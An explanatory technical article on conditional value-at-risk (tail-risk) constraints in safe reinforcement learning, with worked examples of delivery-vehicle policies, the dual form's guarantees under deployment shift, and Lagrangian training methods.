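# Tail-risk (CVaR) constraints over scenario distributions in safe reinforcement learning

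## What does it mean to cap an agent's cost over many scenarios?

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error and must keep some kind of harm within a limit. A tail-risk constraint limits the average harm over the worst fraction of cases, say the worst 10%. The usual constraint caps the average over all cases, and the strictest caps the single worst case, so a tail-risk constraint lies between the two in strictness.

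The statistic in such a constraint is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk or superquantile. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000) proposed choosing investment portfolios to keep the average of the worst losses low. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) surveys the use of measures of this kind in reliability analysis, engineering design, defence planning and machine learning.

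### The agent, its cost and its scenarios

A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and repeats this until the run, called an episode, ends. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. For a delivery vehicle, the reward might be the number of parcels it delivers.

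Training on that reward alone would favour speeding, so designers add a separate safety cost, which might be 1 for a near miss and 50 for a collision. The total cost over an episode, C, is never negative. The designer sets a budget d and looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those that keep some statistic of C at or below d. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call this a constrained Markov decision process and describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field. Training instead on the reward minus some multiple of the cost requires someone to tune the multiple, and Kushwaha and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee the cost will stay under any particular limit.

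C varies from one episode to the next, partly because of conditions that the agent does not choose and that stay the same for the whole episode, such as the weather, the traffic or the mass of the load. A scenario is one setting of these conditions. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a grid of driving tasks that differ in weather and traffic density. Of the two policies it compares, the one that earns more on average over the grid does worse on the dangerous tasks.

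Choosing between two such policies requires some idea of how often each scenario comes up. A reference distribution P gives these probabilities. It is normally the designer's best estimate of the scenario frequencies in deployment, and it may be wrong.

### Three caps and three policies

Requiring C to stay below 5 is ambiguous because C varies across scenarios. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, treats this as the core difficulty of the subject, because one must replace a random cost with a single number before constraining it.

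The expected-cost constraint, E[C] ≤ d, limits the mean cost over scenarios drawn from P. Most work in safe reinforcement learning uses it. Rockafellar calls it "generally ridiculous" for constraints, since nobody would accept a structure that is safe only on average. That is a little harsh, and he concedes that averages suit long-run operations in which ups and downs can safely cancel. An average works for a fleet owner who pays for scraped bumpers, but not for a pedestrian, whose injury isn't offset by safe trips elsewhere.

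The worst-case constraint requires the maximum cost, taken over every scenario with nonzero probability, to stay at or below d. Minimax training similarly optimises performance in the single worst scenario. The constraint is attractive because nobody has to estimate how rare each scenario is. But a one-in-a-million scenario can determine how the agent behaves in all the others, and there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint. Rockafellar gives the example of structures that must survive storms, floods or earthquakes, where there may be no available design that guarantees compliance. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of medical treatments in which a death is sometimes unavoidable, so trying to improve the worst case may be meaningless.

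The CVaR constraint caps the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. A tail level of α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Finance texts usually label the same quantity by 1 − α, which is 0.9 here.

A small example shows how much the three constraints can differ. A vehicle meets an ordinary scenario 90% of the time, a hard one 9% of the time and an extreme one 1% of the time. Three policies are available, and for simplicity, each policy's cost depends only on the scenario.

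| Policy | Reward | Cost, ordinary | Cost, hard | Cost, extreme | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Maximum cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 40 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 40 |
| Measured | 9 | 0.3 | 2 | 15 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 15 |
| Slow | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 5 |

The hard and extreme scenarios make up exactly the worst 10%, so the fast policy's CVaR is (0.01 × 40 + 0.09 × 3) / 0.1 = 6.7.

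With a budget of 5, all three policies satisfy the mean constraint, and the fast one is chosen because it has the highest reward, even though its cost reaches eight times the budget in one episode out of a hundred. Only the slow policy satisfies the worst-case constraint, but choosing it gives up more than half the reward. The fast policy fails the CVaR constraint. The measured policy satisfies it with a CVaR of 3.3 and is chosen because its reward of 9 is higher than the slow policy's 4.

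The mean does badly here partly because 5 is a lax budget for a mean. A mean budget of 0.7 would also rule out the fast policy and select the measured one. But it would accept a policy with costs of 0, 0 and 60, which has the same mean as the measured policy, 0.6. The CVaR of that policy is 6, which is over the budget of 5. Tightening a mean constraint reduces the total harm but still allows all of it to fall in one scenario.

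### Computing the tail average

To compute CVaR from a list of outcomes, rank them by cost with the worst first, take them in order until their probabilities add up to α, and average what you have taken. The only catch is that the probabilities rarely add up to exactly α. For the fast policy at α = 0.05, the extreme scenario supplies 1 percentage point and the hard scenario has 9 to offer where only 4 are needed. The answer is to use 4 of the 9:

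(0.01 × 40 + 0.04 × 3) / 0.05 = 10.4

In general, with costs c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, let k be the first outcome at which the running total of probability reaches α. Then

CVaR = (1/α) × [p₁c₁ + … + pₖ₋₁cₖ₋₁ + (α − p₁ − … − pₖ₋₁) × cₖ]

Ties cause no trouble. If several outcomes share the cost at the cutoff, it makes no difference which of them supplies the last fraction.

*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) works out this splitting rule because two simpler methods can give wrong answers. In the example, averaging every outcome at or above the cutoff gives 6.7, and averaging only the outcomes strictly above it gives 40. The true value always lies between these two averages or equals one of them. This issue comes up whenever the list of scenarios is finite, and it is easy to get wrong in code. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional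 Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives a second example, with six equally likely scenarios and a tail of five twelfths. The tail holds two and a half scenarios, so the two worst get a weight of two fifths each and the third worst gets one fifth.

Splitting also makes CVaR change smoothly with α. At α = 1, the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR equals the mean. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR rises towards the maximum cost. Rockafellar states both limits, and the three policies show the full range.

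| α | Fast | Measured | Slow | Best policy with a CVaR budget of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.59 | Fast |
| 0.2 | 3.45 | 1.80 | 0.95 | Fast |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | Measured |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 1.8 | Measured |
| 0.01 | 40 | 15 | 5 | Slow |

The fast policy satisfies the constraint when α is above about 0.135, and the measured policy does when α is above about 0.043. The choice of α therefore matters as much as the choice of budget, and the mathematics does not determine which α to use.

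With a finite list of scenarios, CVaR reaches the maximum cost before α reaches 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that this happens once α is smaller than the probability of the worst outcome. A designer who has twenty equally likely test scenarios and sets α = 0.05 has written a worst-case constraint, even if it is called a CVaR constraint.

### From a tail average to a failure rate

A cap on CVaR also limits how often the cost goes over budget. If CVaR at level α is at most d, then no more than a fraction α of outcomes cost more than d. If a larger fraction did, every outcome in the worst α would cost more than d, so their average, the CVaR, would also exceed d. For the measured policy, a CVaR below 5 at α = 0.1 guarantees that at most one outcome in ten costs more than 5, and the actual figure is one in a hundred.

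Because costs are never negative, the cap also limits how often costs far above the budget can occur. If the worst tenth of outcomes averages 5 or less, at most a tenth of that tenth, or 1% of all outcomes, can cost 50 or more. In general, for any k above 1, at most a share α/k of outcomes can cost k times the budget or more.

The cap does not limit how bad a single outcome can be. With α = 0.1 and d = 5, a scenario with a 1% probability may cost up to 50, and one with a 0.01% probability may cost up to 5,000. The measured policy meets the cap even though it costs 15, three times the budget, in the extreme scenario. Someone who cannot tolerate that outcome, however rare, needs a worst-case constraint, at least for that scenario.

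A policy that meets the CVaR constraint at level α also goes over budget at most α of the time, but the reverse is not always true. The fast policy goes over the budget of 5 only 1% of the time, well within a 10% allowance, and still fails the CVaR constraint. Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On Buffered Failure Probability in Design and Optimization of Structures*, quantify the gap between the two requirements with the buffered failure probability, which is the size of the tail whose average cost equals the threshold. It is about 13.5% for the fast policy and 4.3% for the measured policy, although each goes over budget in only 1% of cases. Requiring the buffered probability to be at most α is the same as capping CVaR at level α.

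Rockafellar and Royset say that the buffered failure probability usually overstates the failure probability only modestly. In their own example, though, it is more than twice as large. The outcome is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and anything above 0 counts as failure, which gives a failure probability of 0.16 and a buffered one of 0.38. A CVaR constraint is therefore stricter than necessary for a designer who cares only about how often failures happen, not how large they are.

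### Why not cap a quantile?

That designer could more simply require the cost to stay within d in at least a share 1 − α of cases. This caps a quantile of the cost, which finance calls value-at-risk. Industry regulations already relied on it by the time CVaR appeared. Rockafellar and Uryasev object that value-at-risk gives "no handle on the extent of the losses" beyond the cutoff.

The cost that each policy stays within 90% of the time, its 90% quantile, is 0.2 for the fast policy, 0.3 for the measured one and 0.5 for the slow one. By this measure the fast policy is the safest of the three, even though its cost in the extreme scenario is 40. If that cost rose to 4,000, the quantile would still be 0.2, while the CVaR would rise from 6.7 to 402.7.

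Rockafellar and Royset construct a similar case in engineering. Two designs must carry a load of 100, and each has an average strength of 150. The strength of one follows a normal distribution, and the strength of the other never falls below 98.4. Each fails with a probability of about 4.3 in 10,000. The normal design falls short by more than 2 units with a probability of about 2.6 in 10,000, and the bounded design never does. The failure probability does not reflect this difference, but the buffered probability is somewhat higher for the normal design, at 11.3 in 10,000 against about 9.7 for the bounded one.

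The quantile of a total cost can also exceed the sum of the quantiles of its parts. Suppose an agent faces two independent hazards, each of which costs 100 with a probability of 4%. At α = 0.05, the quantile of each cost is 0 because 4% is below 5%. But at least one hazard strikes 7.8% of the time, so the quantile of the total is 100. The CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. In this example, it is 80 for each hazard and 103.2 for the total. This property is part of why Rockafellar and others call CVaR, but not value-at-risk, a coherent measure of risk. CVaR is also convenient to compute because it is the minimum of a simple convex function, which training methods exploit.

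Sarykalin and colleagues point out that quantile estimates are statistically more stable than CVaR estimates, and that a quantile ignores the far tail, which can be an advantage when the model of that tail is poor. A CVaR computed from a bad model may perform worse on new data than a quantile would.

That can be a good reason for an investor to use the quantile. It is much less persuasive for safety, where poorly understood scenarios are a large part of the reason for having a constraint. Still, the warning applies to the numbers. If the simulator understates the measured policy's cost in the extreme scenario, and the true cost is above 32 instead of 15, the policy breaks its budget even though its calculated CVaR is only 3.3.

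### Bad scenarios and bad episodes

In the example, each policy had one cost per scenario, but real costs also vary between episodes of the same scenario. On the same icy road with the same traffic, a pedestrian may step out on one trip and not on the next. "The worst 10%" can therefore mean the worst 10% of scenarios or the worst 10% of episodes.

The scenario-level tail is the worst fraction α of scenarios, ranked by the average cost within each. The episode-level tail is the worst fraction α of single episodes, ranked by the cost that actually occurred. Greenberg and colleagues use the scenario level, ranking tasks by the policy's expected return in each. They contrast this with the usual practice in risk-averse reinforcement learning of ranking individual returns.

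Scenario-level and episode-level CVaR can differ widely. Suppose that in every scenario an episode costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. The mean cost of each scenario is then 10, so the scenario-level CVaR is 10 for any α. The worst tenth of episodes all cost 100, so the episode-level CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. With a budget of 20, this agent would meet a scenario-level constraint even though its episode-level CVaR is five times the budget.

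The tail average over episodes is always at least as large as the tail average over scenarios. The worst tenth of scenarios accounts for a tenth of all episodes, and those episodes can't average more than the worst tenth of episodes does. A cap on the episode-level tail therefore caps the scenario-level tail too, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose an agent's cost is 0 or 20 with equal probability in every scenario, and the budget d is 10. Every scenario averages exactly 10, so the scenario-level constraint holds at every α, yet half of all episodes cost twice the budget. The scenario-level constraint guarantees that at most a share α of scenarios has an average cost above d, but this failure-rate guarantee does not extend to individual episodes.

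Which tail to use depends on who bears the cost and how often they face it. Greenberg and colleagues consider a product with many clients, each of whom is a scenario. A client who runs the same cooling system for years experiences close to its average cost, so the worry is that a tenth of the clients have a bad system. Taking the tail over scenarios suits that case, but it works much less well for a vehicle that can kill someone on a single trip, because the person it hits gets no benefit from the safe trips on the same road.

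## What does a tail constraint guarantee if deployment differs from training?

An agent will rarely meet scenarios in exactly the proportions of the reference distribution P. If a delivery company estimates P from a mild year, its vehicles may face three times as much ice the next year. Most guarantees in safe reinforcement learning don't cover such a shift. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses diabetes treatment as its test case, notes that guarantees proved for a fixed environment often fail to extend to a changed one. Research on changed environments has mostly studied reward, and safety constraints remain largely unexplored.

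If CVaR at level α is at most d under P, the mean cost is guaranteed to be at most d under every deployment distribution in which no scenario is more than 1/α times as common as under P. At α = 0.1, the guarantee holds as long as no scenario becomes more than ten times as common.

### The tail average as a worst-case mean

An adversary could pick the deployment mix Q to maximize the mean cost of a fixed policy, subject to a limit on the density ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely a scenario is under Q than under P. If the limit is 1/α, each scenario's probability qᵢ under Q can be at most pᵢ/α.

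The best plan is greedy. The adversary gives the costliest scenario as much probability as the limit permits, moves on to the next costliest, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. Any other mix leaves a costly scenario below its limit while a cheaper one holds some probability, and moving probability from the cheaper scenario to the costlier one raises the mean. If the probability runs out at scenario k, the mean cost is

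(p₁/α) × c₁ + … + (pₖ₋₁/α) × cₖ₋₁ + (1 − (p₁ + … + pₖ₋₁)/α) × cₖ

Taking 1/α outside the whole expression gives exactly the earlier formula for CVaR, including the split at the cutoff. Therefore

CVaR at level α = the maximum of E_Q[C] over all Q with qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α for every i

This is the dual form of CVaR. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) compare the greedy step to packing a knapsack with items that can be divided.

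The bound on deployment follows because no permitted mix can have a higher mean than the maximum. It is also the best possible bound. The adversary's mix is permitted, so a policy whose CVaR exceeds d will break the budget on that mix.

The results below show how the measured policy from the earlier example, with costs of 0.3, 2 and 15, performs on four mixes. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.3.

| Deployment mix | Ordinary | Hard | Extreme | Largest density ratio | Mean cost |
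| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference distribution P | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 | 0.60 |
| Hard and extreme tripled | 70% | 27% | 3% | 3 | 1.20 |
| Worst mix within the limit | 0% | 90% | 10% | 10 | 3.3 |
| A mix beyond the limit | 0% | 70% | 30% | 30 | 5.9 |

Tripling the probabilities of the hard and extreme scenarios doubles the mean cost to 1.20, well under the bound of 3.3. A mix of 70% hard and 30% extreme scenarios has a mean cost of 5.9, which exceeds both the bound and the budget of 5. The guarantee doesn't cover this mix, because the extreme scenario is 30 times as common as under P and the guarantee allows at most a factor of 10.

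The guarantee covers the mean cost in deployment but not the tail. On the tripled mix, the worst tenth of scenarios consists of the 3% that are extreme and another 7% that are hard. This is the same 70/30 mix of hard and extreme scenarios as in the last row, so the CVaR is 5.9. The measured policy would violate its constraint if the constraint were recomputed on the tripled mix, even though its mean cost there is only 1.20.

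Constraining a smaller tail under P fixes this, because density ratios multiply. If Q makes no scenario more than r times as likely as P does, then the worst fraction β of Q makes no scenario more than r/β times as likely as P does. To keep the worst tenth within budget after any threefold shift, a designer must therefore constrain the worst thirtieth under P.

### Every group above a certain size

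A distribution Q that respects the same limit can also describe a subpopulation instead of a shift, one that makes up a fraction α of P. Because α × qᵢ is never larger than pᵢ, subtracting αQ from P leaves no negative probabilities, and the remainder adds up to 1 − α. P is therefore a mixture of Q, with weight α, and another distribution, with weight 1 − α.

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) uses this equivalence to interpret CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. If a policy has a CVaR of at most 5 at α = 0.1, its mean cost is at most 5 in every group of scenarios that makes up at least a tenth of P, even if no one specified the groups beforehand.

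That is useful because the groups with poor performance are often combinations of attributes. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, studied a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Splitting patients by age and race together revealed significant variation in the model's error that splitting by either one alone did not. Similarly, a vehicle might do well on wet roads and well at dusk, but badly on wet roads at dusk.

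Groups smaller than α get weaker protection, just as single rare scenarios do. If wet roads at dusk make up 2% of trips, the mean cost on those trips can reach 25.

### Shifts between scenarios and within them

So far the adversary has changed only how often each scenario occurs, which matches the scenario-level tail. For example, it can make icy roads more common, but it can't make pedestrians step out more often when the road is icy.

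With the episode-level tail, the adversary reweights individual episodes, so it can do both. Multiplying the probability of every episode in a scenario by the same factor reproduces any scenario-level shift with the same density ratio, so the episode-level CVaR is at least as large as the scenario-level CVaR. *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures* (2020) uses the term dilatation monotonicity for the general property that averaging within groups never increases risk.

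*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) studies the same distinction in prediction problems. The two versions coincide when the inputs fully determine the outcome. Here, that means each scenario has a single fixed cost, as in the table above.

Otherwise, the gap can be large. In the earlier example, an episode in any scenario has a cost of 100 with probability 0.1 and a cost of 0 the rest of the time, so the scenario-level CVaR is 10 at every α. If accidents become twice as likely in deployment, the mean cost rises to 20. This is above the scenario-level CVaR from training for any choice of α, but equal to the episode-level CVaR at α = 0.5.

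Duchi and colleagues argue that applying the constraint at the episode level is often too conservative, because it can focus on cases with high observed loss, which may be bad luck, rather than cases with high expected loss. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) found a related problem in a bird image classifier trained to minimise the CVaR of its loss over single pictures. The worst-served group was about 1% of the training data and made up only 1% to 10% of the high-loss tail during training, so much of the training effort went to other pictures. Accuracy on that group rose from 72.6% to 75.9%, while a method that used group labels reached 91.4%. The tail average still bounds the loss of any large enough group.

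The scenario-level bound assumes that costs within each scenario stay the same, which can fail without being noticed. Duchi and colleagues warn about unmeasured variables that differ between groups. For example, data used to predict reoffending may include the type of crime but not the offender's income or location. Similarly, a vehicle's scenario might record weather and traffic but not whether the route passes a school. If deployment routes pass more schools than training routes did, costs rise within every scenario and the bound no longer applies. Adding schools to the scenario description solves this particular problem.

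Recent papers use both versions. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) evaluates the mean risk over the hardest 10% of tasks, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constrains the tail of the total cost per run. Readers can infer little about robustness from a published CVaR unless they know which version it is.

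### Shifts in how the surroundings behave

A simulator can be slightly wrong at each step of an episode. Its transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given state and action, may understate how often a wheel slips or a pedestrian turns. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) connected such errors to the episode-level tail in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*.

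Chow and colleagues consider an adversary that multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors that keep their sum at 1. The product of the factors over any episode must not exceed a budget η. They prove that the highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals CVaR at level 1/η. A budget of 10 corresponds to the worst tenth of episodes.

The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. When the adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor, the trajectory's probability is multiplied by the product of those factors. This product is the trajectory's density ratio, and limiting it to η gives the dual form of CVaR with α = 1/η.

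To reach the maximum, the adversary may need to remember the episode so far. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that the perturbed transition probabilities must in general depend on the history. An adversary without memory has fewer options, so CVaR is still a valid upper bound on the damage it can do.

An adversary that can multiply the probability of any whole trajectory by at most a given factor is much weaker than one that can apply that factor at every step. Suppose a vehicle crosses ten junctions and has an independent 10% chance of a near miss, with a cost of 1, at each. The mean cost is 1. An adversary that can multiply the chance of a near miss by ten at every junction can make all ten certain, raising the cost to 10, although such a trip has a probability of only one in ten billion under P. If the factor of ten instead limits the whole trip, the adversary can raise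 the mean cost only to 2.85, the CVaR at α = 0.1.

Chow and colleagues describe guarding against the worst case at every step as very conservative. Queeney and Benosman (2023) use a version of this approach in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applying a risk measure such as CVaR at every step over a distribution of possible transition models. They prove that this amounts to guarding against a worst-case reweighting of the models, chosen separately for each state and action. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, the policies performed well and stayed safe across a range of perturbed test environments.

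The drawback of the milder adversary is that small persistent errors add up. If the true chance of a near miss is 30% at every junction, the mean cost is 3, which exceeds the bound of 2.85. The error only triples the chance at each step, but it makes a trip with several near misses far more than ten times as likely. A per-step limit of three would cover this case and give a bound of exactly 3. The whole-trajectory budget is better suited to occasional departures from the model than to a parameter that is wrong all the time. A designer who suspects a persistent error can instead treat each plausible value of the parameter as a separate scenario.

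Chow and colleagues also computed two route-finding policies for a simulated map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, one to minimise mean cost and the other to minimise CVaR at α = 0.11. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran both policies 400 times. The mean-cost policy failed in over 120 runs and the CVaR policy in 5, while the cost of the CVaR policy's successful trips was about 4% higher.

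This is encouraging, but it doesn't really test the theorem. When an obstacle moves into a free cell, a collision becomes possible where it was impossible before, and multiplying the old probabilities can't produce that change. The CVaR policy probably did well because it stayed farther from the obstacles, which is a common but not guaranteed side effect of avoiding bad tails.

A later correction to the same work leaves the theorem intact. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed that the algorithm of Chow and colleagues for finding the policy with the lowest CVaR can miss that policy, however fine the discretization. The deployment bound still holds because it needs only the CVaR of the deployed policy, and the decomposition of CVaR behind the algorithm remains correct for evaluating a fixed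 policy.

### When only part of the deployment changes

The bound so far covers the case where the entire deployment shifts to the worst permitted mix of scenarios. This is often too pessimistic. For example, a fleet may keep most of its old routes and add a few in a new city.

Suppose that a share 1 − ε of deployment episodes still follows P, and the remaining share ε follows some mix Q within the limit of 1/α. The overall mean is (1 − ε) × E_P[C] + ε × E_Q[C]. The first expectation is the ordinary mean, and the second is at most the CVaR, so

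mean cost in deployment ≤ (1 − ε) × mean + ε × CVaR

For the measured policy with ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 1.14. Gotoh and colleagues show that this formula gives the exact worst case, which occurs when Q is the worst tenth.

The bound increases linearly with ε, with a slope equal to the CVaR minus the mean, which Gotoh and colleagues call the worst-case sensitivity. This slope is 2.7 for the measured policy and 5.85 for the fast one, so a given amount of shift can hurt the fast policy about twice as much.

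Even so, the fast policy stays within the budget of 5 until about 71% of its deployment has shifted. A designer who has good evidence that at least half of all trips will still resemble P could reasonably accept this policy, although it fails the CVaR constraint at α = 0.1. The constraint is stricter than that designer needs.

### Choosing the tail level

The dual form lets us choose α by estimating how much more common any scenario could plausibly become in deployment. If the estimate is r times, the corresponding choice is α = 1/r.

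Suppose the designer thinks that in a bad winter the hard scenario could rise from 9% to 30% of trips and the extreme one from 1% to 5%. These are increases by factors of 3.3 and 5, so α = 0.2 is enough. The fast policy has a CVaR of 3.45 at that level and passes. Its mean cost in the bad winter would be 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.03, which is within the bound. With α = 0.1, the designer would have rejected the fast policy to protect against shifts twice as large as the worst expected.

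Choosing r is harder. A company that operates in several cities could divide each scenario's frequency in each city by its overall frequency and take the largest ratio. Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of the smallest group that deserves protection. In the warfarin data, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the total, which gives α = 0.05. Duchi and Namkoong consider the right choice an open question. They suggest splitting the available data into deliberately dissimilar groups and picking the setting with the best worst-group performance, but note that the formal guarantee still covers only shifts within the chosen limit.

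Instead of fixing α, Li and colleagues fix the highest acceptable loss and look for the smallest α at which the worst-case mean still meets it. They call this α a certificate of robustness. For the policies here, with a budget of 5, it is the buffered failure probability from before, about 13.5% for the fast policy and 4.3% for the measured one. Its reciprocal is the largest density ratio at which the policy is guaranteed to stay within the budget. The fast policy is therefore safe on any mix with ratios up to 7.4, and the measured policy up to about 23. The slow policy stays within the budget in every scenario, so it is safe on every mix of the three. These numbers are probably more useful for deciding whether to deploy than a pass or fail at a fixed α.

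This method handles very rare scenarios poorly. If the designer assigns a scenario a probability of one in 10,000 but its true probability could be one in 500, the ratio is 20, and α has to fall to 0.05 for all the other scenarios too. It is better to raise that scenario's probability in P to the highest plausible value and keep a larger α. The bound still holds because it applies to any reference distribution, including the mixture of scenarios used in training.

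Suppose a condition varies continuously, such as the mass of a load that follows a normal distribution, and loads in deployment are heavier by half a standard deviation. The density ratio then grows without limit as the load gets heavier, so strictly speaking no α covers the shift. This hardly matters in practice, because at α = 0.1 the ratio passes 10 only for loads about 4.9 standard deviations above the training mean, and fewer than one deployment episode in 100,000 has a load that heavy.

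A slightly more general bound covers cases like this one. If Q exceeds the scenarios' probability limits by a total of e, the excess adds at most e times the highest cost, so the mean in deployment is at most CVaR + e × (maximum cost). In the 70/30 mix, the extreme scenario exceeds its limit of 10% by 20 percentage points, so the bound is 3.3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6.3, compared with an actual mean of 5.9. A small excess therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, unless the maximum cost is very large.

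### A tighter mean budget as a substitute

A designer who wants this protection but has only software for expected-cost constraints can simply tighten the budget. Costs are never negative, so the worst fraction α of outcomes can't contribute more than the whole mean. Dividing by α gives

CVaR ≤ mean / α

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states the same inequality. A mean cost of at most αd therefore guarantees both a CVaR of at most d and the whole deployment bound.

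With α = 0.1 and d = 5, the mean budget is 0.5. The fast, measured and slow policies all exceed it, with means of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.59. The slow policy fails even though its cost never exceeds 5 in any scenario, because 0.45 of its mean comes from small costs in ordinary conditions. The inequality counts those costs as if they could all end up in the tail.

A tightened mean constraint is a much better substitute for a CVaR constraint when costs are rare. If an agent incurs any cost in no more than 10% of outcomes, the whole mean comes from the worst tenth, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is exactly ten times the mean. The two constraints then accept the same policies. This could easily happen with a cost that counts only collisions, where a CVaR constraint adds nothing beyond a stricter mean budget unless α is smaller than the share of outcomes with a collision.

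### Shifts outside the guarantee

The largest gap is scenarios that have zero probability under P. Multiplying zero by 1/α still gives zero, so no α covers them. Suppose the designers never considered floods, and 1% of deployment trips meet one at a cost of 1,000. Floods then add 10 to the mean cost, but a CVaR computed without them doesn't include this increase. Had the designers given floods a probability of 0.1%, floods alone would have contributed 0.001 × 1,000 / 0.1 = 10 to the CVaR, and the policy would have failed the constraint. However, the designers can only include floods if they think of them and can simulate them.

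Another family of methods can reach scenarios outside P. Duchi and Namkoong describe Wasserstein balls, which limit how far probability may move between similar scenarios rather than how much any one scenario's probability may grow. The adversary can then shift some probability from heavy rain to slightly heavier rain that P never included. But the resulting optimization problems are tractable only in restrictive cases, and someone has to define the distance between scenarios. Gotoh and colleagues show that for small shifts the result depends on the steepest rise in cost between a known scenario and any other, which is hard to know for conditions that nobody has simulated.

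Reweighting also doesn't correct a wrong cost function. If true costs are at most 20% higher than recorded ones, the bound rises by at most 20%, and a designer can allow for that by setting a stricter limit. But if the cost function includes collisions and omits blocked ambulances, blocking an ambulance adds nothing to the CVaR, even in the worst case.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to a fixed policy whose CVaR is known. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, its policy and CVaR change. Estimating CVaR from a limited number of episodes also introduces sampling error.

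## How is a policy trained to satisfy a tail constraint?

Checking a finished policy against a CVaR constraint only requires ranking its outcomes and averaging the worst tenth. Training is harder because each policy update can change which outcomes fall in that tenth. Most training methods avoid this problem by using a formula that doesn't require ranking.

### Replacing the ranking with a threshold

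Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in their 2000 paper that

CVaR at level α = min over t of [ t + E[(C − t)⁺] / α ]

Here t is a threshold, and (C − t)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds t, or 0 if it doesn't. For the measured policy, with costs of 0.3, 2 and 15 and α = 0.1, the bracket equals 6 at t = 0, 3.3 at t = 1 and 6 at t = 5. The minimum is 3.3, the same CVaR that ranking gives.

Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(C > t)/α. The bracket therefore shrinks as long as more than a share α of outcomes have a cost above t, and it is smallest when t is the threshold where the worst share α of outcomes begins. At t = 0, the bracket equals the mean cost divided by α, which is the crude bound behind a tightened mean budget.

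The bracketed expression in the formula is at least as large as the CVaR for every t, so a policy satisfies the constraint if the expression is at or below d for at least one t. Once t is fixed, the expression is an ordinary expected value, which standard methods can handle. Training can therefore search for a policy and a threshold t together.

### One round of training

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, built a training algorithm on this formula. It puts a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit by which the bracket exceeds the budget. In their version a single cost appears in both the objective and the constraint. With a separate reward, the combined objective is

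L = E[reward] − λ × ( t + E[(C − t)⁺]/α − d )

Training adjusts the policy and t to raise L, and adjusts λ to lower it. Suppose α = 0.1, d = 5 and t is currently 4. The algorithm runs the current policy for 100 episodes. Of these, 15 cost more than 4, and those 15 cost 10 on average. The algorithm then updates the policy, t and λ.

1. **Threshold.** The share of episodes above t is 15% and should be 10%, so t moves up.
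2. **Policy.** Each episode gets a score equal to its reward minus λ(C − t)⁺/α. With λ = 0.05, an episode that cost 24 loses 10 points. The update makes the actions of high-scoring episodes more likely. The 85 cheap episodes lose nothing, so only their reward counts.
3. **Multiplier.** The bracket comes to 4 + (0.15 × 6)/0.1 = 13, which is 8 over budget, so λ rises. If the bracket were under budget, λ would fall, but never below 0.

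The threshold t is updated with the largest step sizes, the policy with smaller ones, and the multiplier with the smallest, so t has nearly settled for the current policy before the policy changes much. Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove that the procedure converges to a local solution, where small changes to the policy no longer help, though a much better policy may exist. They assume that at least one policy meets the constraint.

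*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) gives the current general form of this approach. An optimized certainty equivalent is a risk measure with the same form as the formula above, but with other functions allowed in place of (C − t)⁺/α. When t and λ are fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, so any standard algorithm can update the policy. Lee and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO) and take gradient steps on t and λ around those updates.

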